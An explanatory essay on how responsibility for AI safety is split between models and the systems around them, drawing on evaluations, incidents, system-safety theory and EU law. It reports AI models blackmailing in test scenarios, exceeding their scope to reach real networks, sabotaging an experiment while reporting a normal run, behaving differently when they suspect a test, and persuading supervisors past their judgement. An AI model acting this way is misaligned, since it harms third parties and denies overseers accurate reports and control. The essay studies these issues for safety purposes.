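Critics also object that the scenarios are contrived, and the researchers largely agree. Lynch and colleagues write that they deliberately searched for failures. In their 2025 study, they left the models few other ways to achieve their goals and put the compromising emails where the models would find them. A 96% blackmail rate in such a scenario is almost no evidence of how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone.

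Some misbehaviour has since affected people outside the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The exercise was not designed to tempt the model to go beyond its scope, but in 9 of 43 runs the model did so in ways that affected real people and organisations.

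The surroundings also contributed. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its usual practice then, and the model ran without the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's generally available models. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access in such tests. That removes the opportunity with little downside in a test, but many useful agents need the internet for their work.

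Four other incidents are harder to assign. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed its targets were imaginary could count as aligned by Christiano's definition, since it was trying to do what the testers wanted, but one that saw signs the targets were real and carried on would be harder to excuse.

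Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence in the four incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

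### Models that suspect a test

The argument from unintended aims predicts that a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not control whether the model believed the situation was real, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

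A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make little difference to its behavior, or conceivably make it worse, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may be more willing to play a harmful role. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test more often than any other model, and it also sabotaged the most. It secretly sabotaged only slightly more often in the runs where it voiced this suspicion, and there were too few runs to tell whether even that difference was real.

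In tests reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these audit figures and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

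The fall from 39% to 3.1% is hard to interpret without the missing measurement. Mythos 5.2 may be less inclined to act unsafely wherever people use it, or it may be better at noticing when someone is testing it. The first change would make it safer in any surroundings, but the second would do so only in surroundings that look like a test. Højmark and colleagues' approach could help separate these explanations because it uses training, rather than a staged scene, to change what a model believes. A developer could teach one copy of a model that such settings are always tests and another that they are always real, then compare what the two copies do.

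## How a model's abilities limit what its surroundings can do

A model's abilities can limit a deployed system even if the model has no aims of its own. If the model is too weak for its role, the people and software around it may be able to compensate only by doing the work themselves. If it is more capable than the people who check it, they may miss its mistakes. Replacing a weak model with a more capable one can make up for the weakness but also make checking harder.

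### An assistant with all the instructions

In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients who practised dressing a mock wound at a clinic. A voice assistant operated by a researcher guided them through 14 steps. The patients asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed an answer. Answering 67 of those 160 required more than knowledge of the procedure, such as knowing what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?") or had already done.

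The researchers then put the same questions to seven language models, giving them more information each time:

| Information given to the model | Average share of responses with an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation during the current step | 68% |
| The conversation and the full 14-step procedure | 63% |
| The conversation, the procedure and a four-page care handout vetted by clinicians | 55% |

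Better scaffolding lowered the error rate by 13 percentage points without any change to the models. But even with all the information, the best model made an error in 39% of its responses.

Neither the models nor the experts who wrote the reference answers could see the patients, and both worked from the same text. When a patient asked whether something was the tape, the expert answer described what the tape looks like so that the patient could check. Models often just said yes. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the experts wrote their answers afterwards and those answers set the standard, but it shows that a useful reply was possible without seeing the patient. The largest group of errors was wrong advice about the procedure or the medicine, which had less to do with what the models could see.

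Some of the extra information also caused new mistakes. After the models received the full procedure, 35 responses began to mention a later step before the patient had finished the current one, while only 7 stopped doing so. One patient asked, "Do I do it?" while washing their hands. With the procedure in its input, GPT-4o could identify the next step but not how far the patient had got, and it went on to explain where to put the bag of supplies.

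These results do not establish a ceiling for any of the models. A model's ceiling is the best result it could reach in any feasible surroundings. An experiment tries only a few of them, so its best result shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. Bali and colleagues used one general prompt and did not tune it. In a second round, they told models not to assume anything they could not see, and replaced the discontinued models with newer ones. The average error over all three levels of information was 47.5%, compared with 62% in the first round, and the best combination of model and information had an error rate of 28.1%.

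The second round makes instructing the model look like a less promising repair. Claude Haiku 4.5 was explicitly told not to confirm things it could not see, but it still told a patient that a packet appeared to be the Vaseline. A designer could add a camera to supply the missing fact, but the model would still have to use it properly. If a nurse answered such questions instead, the nurse would be doing the model's job. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date.

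### Emergencies without a patient

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Many of Bean and colleagues' participants had left out symptoms, but no patient could do so here because clinicians wrote the 60 cases. The researchers submitted each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The product had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once.

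It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions. The researchers later added four emergencies with more obvious symptoms:

| Emergency | Answers that recommended too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood | 5 of 32 |
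| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 0 of 128 |

The rate over all six conditions is 33 of 192, or 17%. A referee whose report appears with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper noted that the product seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper's first version had suggested. The failures are still serious, because a product that recognises strokes well doesn't thereby help a person having an asthma attack.

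These errors also seem to come more from poor judgement than from missing knowledge. In one answer, the product correctly suspected ketoacidosis but still recommended a doctor's appointment. It recommended the emergency department for every ketoacidosis patient when it had only the symptoms and history. All five ketoacidosis errors came from versions of the case that also included test results, where the product sometimes took a normal potassium level as a reason to wait. As in the wound-care study, correct information sometimes made the advice worse.

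No patient took part in the test, so a patient could not have caused the result. But the test does not isolate the model, because ChatGPT Health has its own scaffolding and the researchers' prompt added more. The prompt required the product to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that prompt on other models. In an asthma case that language models had drafted under a physician's direction, Gemini 3.1 Pro never picked the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care in all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

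On the original four emergency cases, however, free-text answers seemed to make triage worse. Six models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% when they answered freely. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage advised the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as the 24-to-48-hour option. Part of the measured error therefore came from converting prose into four categories. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, so they did not show that it would have done better in another format.

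The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of what the underlying model could achieve, and better evidence about the people around it. Someone who asks whether an asthma attack is an emergency usually cannot tell that the answer is wrong, so even a user who gives the product complete information is not a competent check on it. A fixed rule could send everyone whose inhaler is not working to hospital, but then the rule would be making the decision instead of the model. Making all the advice more cautious would send more people to doctors unnecessarily, and the product already recommended a doctor in 65% of its answers to cases that needed none.

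### When the AI can change the supervisor's mind

An expert could have caught most of the errors in these two studies. Even an expert's judgement may be less reliable with a stronger model, because the model can influence it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

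The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching, where they could see what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by 21p.

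The AI's advantage in the debates seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People were also poor at judging whether claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up, and false claims were associated with about as much change of opinion as true ones.

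In everyday use, a chatbot has much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 American voters use a general-purpose chatbot. With one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

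Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. This doesn't fully explain the chatbot's limited influence, because people whose habits gave it more openings heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Even so, users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have more influence, but it would also be easier to catch.

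Which of these results applies to a supervisor depends on how the supervisor uses the AI. Someone who uses it for recipes and letters is in much the same position as Velez and colleagues' participants. But a manager who asks an AI to defend its plan invites a long, detailed conversation about the subject to be decided, which is where Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects. Neither study tested supervision, and opinions about policy are harder to check than code, which a reviewer can run. The effects in the debates also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that is too late to help a supervisor who has to approve something today.

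If a model can change its user's judgement, that judgement is not an independent safeguard. Suppose an AI proposes a harmful action in 10% of cases and its supervisor misses 20% of harmful proposals. If the AI doesn't influence the supervisor's errors, 2% of all proposals are harmful and get approved. If the AI's explanations make the supervisor miss 60% of harmful proposals, 6% are harmful and get approved. A designer who multiplies the two error rates will get the right result only if the supervisor's rate was measured with the AI's explanations present.

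Scaffolding can restore some of this independence. The result with short, slow messages suggests limiting how much the AI can say and how fast, though shorter explanations leave out things a supervisor may need to know. A designer could also show the supervisor the evidence before the AI's account of it, or give the decision to someone who has not talked to the AI. These measures work better when the person can understand the evidence unaided, and weaker overseers tend to do worse as the gap in ability grows.

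### How many responses a supervisor needs

Even a supervisor whom nobody can mislead needs some way to correct what goes wrong. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved a limit on such correction, which he called the *law of requisite variety*. "Variety" means the number of different possibilities. A regulator detects a disturbance and selects a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. The regulator's purpose is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible, ideally only the good one.

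Suppose there are eight possible disturbances and the regulator has two responses, A and B. Suppose also that under either response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The letters below stand for outcomes, and bold type marks the regulator's choices:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | **p** | q | **r** | s | **t** | u | **v** | w |
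| Response B | q | **p** | s | **r** | u | **t** | w | **v** |

The regulator has reduced eight outcomes to four: p, r, t and v. Four is the minimum, because each letter appears only once in each row, so at most two disturbances can end in the same outcome. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome here, the regulator would need eight responses.

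This seems to be bad news for anyone supervising a capable AI, which can go wrong in far more ways than a person has ready-made corrections. But the limit depends on the condition that one response never gives two disturbances the same outcome, and a veto breaks that condition. Whatever the AI proposes, the outcome is that nothing happens:

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
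| Veto | z | z | z | z | z | z | z | z |

Ashby allowed for such cases. His example is a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of bites and blows to the same negligible effect without any skilled reaction. In his extended version of the law, if one response can give the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). For a veto used alone, *k* is 8 and *c* is 1, so the minimum is one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* says that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, "does not hold in general". It mentions a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving about more or less.

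A supervisor with one button can therefore stop an AI that is far more capable, as long as the AI cannot act without approval. The cost is that the button stops good actions too. To get any use out of the AI, the supervisor has to veto selectively, and this takes the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose that six of an AI's eight proposals are good and worth 1 point each, and that the other two would each do 10 points of damage:

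| What the supervisor does | Result |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 6 − 20 = −14 |
| Vetoes everything | 0 |
| Vetoes only the two harmful proposals | 6 |
| Vetoes one harmful proposal and misses the other | 6 − 10 = −4 |

With these numbers, supervision is better than switching the AI off only if the supervisor misses fewer than 30% of the harmful proposals, so a supervisor who misses half would do better to switch it off. A gap in ability doesn't necessarily stop people from making an AI harmless, but it can stop them from making it both harmless and useful, as the rescue claim requires.

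### What a more capable model contributes

A better model also makes the supervisor's work easier because it makes fewer mistakes. If only one proposal in 80 were harmful, approving everything would earn 79 − 10 = 69 points, and people would no longer have reason to switch the AI off because its supervisor missed half the harmful proposals. The gain would shrink if people then gave the model bigger jobs, in which each mistake did more damage.

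A better model can also involve the user in the task. In the wound-care study, the experts did this in their answers by describing the tape and leaving the patient to look. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free-text answers included advice that depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, which a single-message test cannot credit. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to all users in May 2026, is substantially better on health questions than the version from two months earlier. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, the improvements include recognising urgent situations, explaining uncertainty and asking for relevant details. The weaker models lacked these abilities, and the ChatGPT Health test predates the new model.

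If a model is too weak for its job, making it more capable is almost entirely beneficial, as long as it uses the added ability when asked. In the test with 180 transcripts, for example, Claude followed an instruction to help users check its answers, but GPT-4o did not.

The benefit is less certain when the model is stronger than its supervisor. A model that flags its own errors saves the supervisor much work, but the supervisor then relies on it to report even the errors that would be most useful to hide. This may be the best help people can get if the model is trying to inform them, but a model with another aim can use the same skill to choose which errors to mention. The supervisor may not be able to tell these cases apart by how helpful the explanation seems. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, people's feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims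 as with true ones.

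## How organisations and laws divide responsibility between model and system

Engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power were trying to keep people safe from systems that no supervisor fully understood long before anyone supervised an AI. Many researchers who hold the system view draw on their work, especially *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by Nancy Leveson of MIT. Leveson's central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system, which can be unsafe even when every part works as its designers specified.

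NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both met their specifications. The legs produced spurious electrical signals as they unfolded during the descent, as engineers had expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

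On this account, engineers keep a system safe by enforcing constraints on its behaviour, such as "the engines must run until the craft has landed". Accidents happen when the parts interact in ways that break a constraint. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes enforcement as a loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on its picture of the process it controls, and feedback from the process updates that picture. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light, so he assumed someone had closed them. The ferry capsized and 193 people died.

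### Two loops around one inbox

An AI agent can be both the thing under control and a controller itself, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails took part in two loops. If Yue's diagnosis is right, they looked like this:

| Part of the loop | Yue supervising the agent | The agent managing the inbox |
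|---|---|---|
| Controller | Yue | The model |
| Picture of the process | The agent will wait for approval | A summary without the instruction to wait |
| Action | Typing "STOP OPENCLAW" on a phone | Running commands that delete email |
| Feedback | The commands appearing on the screen | The result of each command |

In Yue's loop, the feedback worked because Yue noticed the deletions as they happened, but the action failed because nothing typed on the phone stopped the agent. A working stop button would have fixed this. In the agent's loop, the actions worked but the agent had the wrong picture of the situation, which a better summary would have fixed.

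Analysts using Leveson's method of hazard analysis examine such loops one at a time. For each action, they ask what happens if the controller omits it, performs it incorrectly, performs it at the wrong moment or stops it too soon. They ask the same questions about safeguards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies the method to products that use machine learning, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers.

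Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology brought these ideas to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. One of his cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. An automated risk classification helped select people, and in Dobbe's analysis it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and took no account of what an accusation would do to a family.

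Dobbe (2025) concludes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that today's models "cannot be safe in isolation". An unreliable model can be part of a safe system. For example, aviation uses imperfect AI weather forecasts, but crews update them with live measurements and train for sudden changes. A reliable model can also do harm, as when someone uses accurate facial recognition to persecute a minority.

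The most detailed application to a current AI product is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They analysed how a typical AI company might use a coding agent internally, based on companies' public documents. Several of the hazards they found require no bad behaviour by the model:

- Monitoring happens after a session ends, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use.
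- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code afresh.
- The company installs a new model, but its monitors are still set up for the old one.
- The published rules name someone who may widen the agent's use, and nobody who may narrow it.

The third hazard has a precedent in the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Before the explosion, everyone believed that a particular liquid could not react with the pellets in the reactor. Leveson writes that tests had once shown this, but the pellets' composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

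Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's operations, so they do not know whether these hazards occur in practice. But no test of a model would have revealed the hazards.

### Parts that work against the controls

Engineers developed most of this theory for parts without goals, such as valves and pressure gauges, which don't behave better during an inspection or try to mislead the operator. When Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment and reported a normal run, the component being controlled was also writing the feedback, and it deliberately misled the controller.

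Some authors who apply system safety to AI acknowledge the difficulty. Carlucci and colleagues use three methods, one of which assumes that people and machines do their best in imperfect conditions. They note that an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring would break this assumption, and they recommend both analysing the system and testing the model. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to address alignment, and that its use for much more advanced AI is an open question.

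The theory can partly address this case. Leveson says the method covers intentional causes of loss as well as accidents, and engineers already use it for security. An analyst can list "the agent files a false report" as a scenario and require feedback that the agent cannot edit. But the analyst has to think of each scenario in advance, and a capable model can look for one that is not on the list.

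Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take a stricter position in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They treat a model's scores on alignment benchmarks as properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" because it draws attention away from how parts interact in real systems. The first point fits the evidence from scaffolding and from users, but the second does not follow from it. Leveson's theory still counts component failures as causes of accidents, alongside interactions, so it allows for a part that is dangerous in almost any system. A model that passes every test but has a bad goal even fits the theory's category of parts that are reliable but unsafe.

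### Choosing a place for an imperfect system

If neither the model nor its surroundings can be perfect, someone has to decide how much misalignment to accept, and where. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make that decision for robots that keep learning after people start using them. They argue that full alignment is impossible because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, because values change, and because nobody knows how to teach a machine all the exceptions to those values.

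Their comparison is a playground. Children will fall however well someone builds it, so the builder limits the height of the fall and softens the ground. By analogy, the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable under three conditions:

1. It is *limited*. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and also on who is exposed and whether anyone can undo the damage.
2. It is *justified*. This depends on who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and whether people who suffer harm can get redress.
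3. The judgement stays *modifiable*. Hotter summers, for example, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

Under the proposal, developers first document what the robot can and cannot do, and remove misleading features such as eyes that do not see. A group of specialists and affected people then lists what could go wrong in a particular setting. The group can approve the robot for that setting, refuse it, or ask for changes to the robot or the surroundings. The robot then goes through a gradual trial in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, with several levels of oversight, before it can be used in private homes.

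At every stage, people must be able to anticipate roughly how the robot might misbehave and to intervene or shut it down. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to living with animals, which do not share human values but are limited by their bodies and habits. People know fairly well what a dog might do and put up fences accordingly.

The comparison is weaker for language models, which van Lier and colleagues leave to future work. A dog's body limits what it can do, but a developer can quickly give a model new abilities, such as access to a bank account. A gradual trial also protects people only if early conduct predicts later conduct, which is doubtful for a model that behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. If anyone can download a model's weights, no group of specialists can keep it out of a particular setting.

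### Grok's image editor

A feature that X launched at the end of 2025 skipped nearly all of these stages. Space Daily's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that X users could alter photographs of real people by sending Grok plain requests such as "put her in a bikini". They no longer needed skill or special software to make such pictures. The photographs were already on X, and Grok posted the results there too.

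The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised.

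It also found 101 images in the sample that probably showed sexualised children, which suggests there were about 23,000 such images overall. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and classification mistakes would widen that range.

Grok typically refused to produce nude images but agreed to put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. With images of adults, part of the difficulty is that a model cannot tell whether the subject has consented, as Narayanan and Kapoor described. That difficulty does not arise with images of children, which a model or filter should refuse whoever asks.

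On January 3, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". The repairs came in this order, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*:

| Date | Change | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | X introduces photo editing | Interface |
| January 9, 2026 | X restricts the feature to paying users | Access |
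| January 14, 2026 | X adds technical limits on edits that undress people | What the service will produce |

After the January 9 change, fewer people could make the images, but paying users still could. X later added stricter limits and eventually blocked worldwide any edits that showed real people in revealing clothing. These limits probably worked as a filter around the model, because the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images after January 14 (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). If the app used the same model, X had made one product safer without changing the model's disposition to make such images.

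The launch met only the last of the conditions in *Acceptable Misalignment*. The harm was widespread and hard to undo, and it fell mainly on people who had not asked for the feature and often did not use it. X revised its judgement, but only after an outcry.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, The New York Times reports, and several countries banned Grok. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Since December 2, 2026, an EU ban has also applied to AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. Compliance with the Digital Services Act depends on what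 a platform did about foreseeable risks, while the ban makes a kind of product illegal whoever runs it.

### What the EU requires of models and of systems

The ban amends the EU's AI Act, which otherwise bases most of a company's duties on whether it supplies a model, supplies a system or uses a system. A *general-purpose model*, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. A *high-risk system* is either intended for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

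| Who has the duty | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | August 2, 2025 |
| Supplier of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |
| Supplier of a high-risk system | Manage risks across the system's life and design it for human oversight | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
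| Organisation using a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor it | The same two dates |

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Europe will therefore have had general duties for models for more than two years before the matching duties for high-risk systems apply.

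Article 14, on human oversight, describes something much like Leveson's loop. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning about bias would not have told the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study which citations were misleading.

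Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act allows a high-risk system to carry some risk, but its supplier must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues observe that the Act does not fully settle how to make that judgement. Dobbe objected in early 2025 that the Act relies on product standards, which concentrate on technical measures and so miss much of what happens in use. Carlucci and colleagues would add regular figures on how controls perform, such as how long it takes to act on a warning. Such figures could reveal problems that even an excellent safety plan would not, such as reviewers no longer having time to read the code.

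The Act's categories also leave gaps. An ordinary chatbot or image editor is usually not high-risk, so Article 14 would not have applied to Grok's image editor even without the delay. But if a company turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it can take on the supplier's duties for the resulting high-risk system and cannot just leave them to whoever trained the model.

### What two developers ask of their models

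Companies also divide this responsibility in their own documents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly describes the values and judgement the company wants the model to have. But Claude is meant to put not undermining human oversight above those values, because training is imperfect and could leave it with bad values that neither Claude nor Anthropic has noticed. Each safeguard, good values and human oversight, is meant to protect people if the other fails.

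The constitution also says that Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude have their own safeguards against misuse, so Claude does not have to refuse every request that someone might abuse. Those businesses accept responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they agree to Anthropic's usage policies.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on authority. They rank instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. The model should not pursue its own goals beyond what these instructions call for. OpenAI presents the document as one part of its approach, alongside usage policies, testing and monitoring.

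Anthropic and OpenAI differ only in degree. Anthropic also ranks whose instructions count, and OpenAI also sets limits that no instruction can override. Both forbid sexual content involving children under any instructions, so both expect the model itself to make the refusal that Grok's service lacked. Neither company relies on the model alone, so neither document fits well with the view that alignment belongs only to the model or only to the whole system. Both documents also describe intended behaviour, which models do not always follow. Mythos 5 went beyond its scope in the AISI exercise after Anthropic had published the constitution.

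### Who gets the blame

Each view gives somebody an excuse. If alignment belongs to the whole system, a developer can say that the model was fine and the customer used it badly. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida in 2016 and its driver died, the company stressed that drivers must stay engaged. American investigators acknowledged the driver's error, but also found that the car's design let him disengage for long periods and that its automation could not recognise a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe uses this case and a similar one involving Uber to argue that operators' errors largely result from their working environment. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI also shifted blame away from the model, though to its own code rather than its users.

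If alignment belongs to the model, the deployer has an excuse to skip its own checks. A hospital, for example, can say that it bought a model the developer called aligned. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing made a comparable argument about a subsystem of the 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the subsystem differed in the new aircraft in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

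The two excuses can reinforce each other, because each company can point to the other's safeguard when it weakens its own. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter catches 90% of the rest, so 1 harmful request in 100 succeeds. The developer then relaxes the model to refuse only 70%, because customers have filters, and 3 in 100 succeed. If a customer then removes its filter because the developer calls the model aligned, 30 in 100 succeed, which is thirty times the original rate.

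Kroll and colleagues argue that many technical AI safety methods push responsibility onto front-line developers or consumers, for instance by leaving users to monitor a product after its release. So the system view does not by itself favour developers. Dobbe holds that once developers know how a model tends to go wrong, the harm is foreseeable and preventing it is their job, because lay users often cannot spot the fault. The participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial are an example of such users.

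Dobbe presents as one of Leveson's lessons that blame is the enemy of safety, because people who fear punishment hide the information that would prevent the next accident. This lesson suits an investigation better than a court. A woman whose photograph Grok altered has a claim against somebody, and telling her that the whole system was at fault would not help her much. Dobbe proposes letting people report problems without fear while still deciding openly who is accountable for what.

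The control loop is a fairer basis for that decision than either view's slogan. Leveson gives every controller responsibility, the authority to act, and accountability through feedback. Someone who has responsibility without the other two is a scapegoat. A patient who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one should not be blamed for trusting it, and a hospital that cannot retrain a model should not answer for its hidden aims. But the hospital can decide where to use the model and who checks it, and the developer can decide what to train and what to disclose, so each is responsible for those choices. These responsibilities do not have to add up to 100%. In the example of the relaxed model and the missing filter, either company could have prevented most of the added harm, so each can be answerable for nearly all of it.
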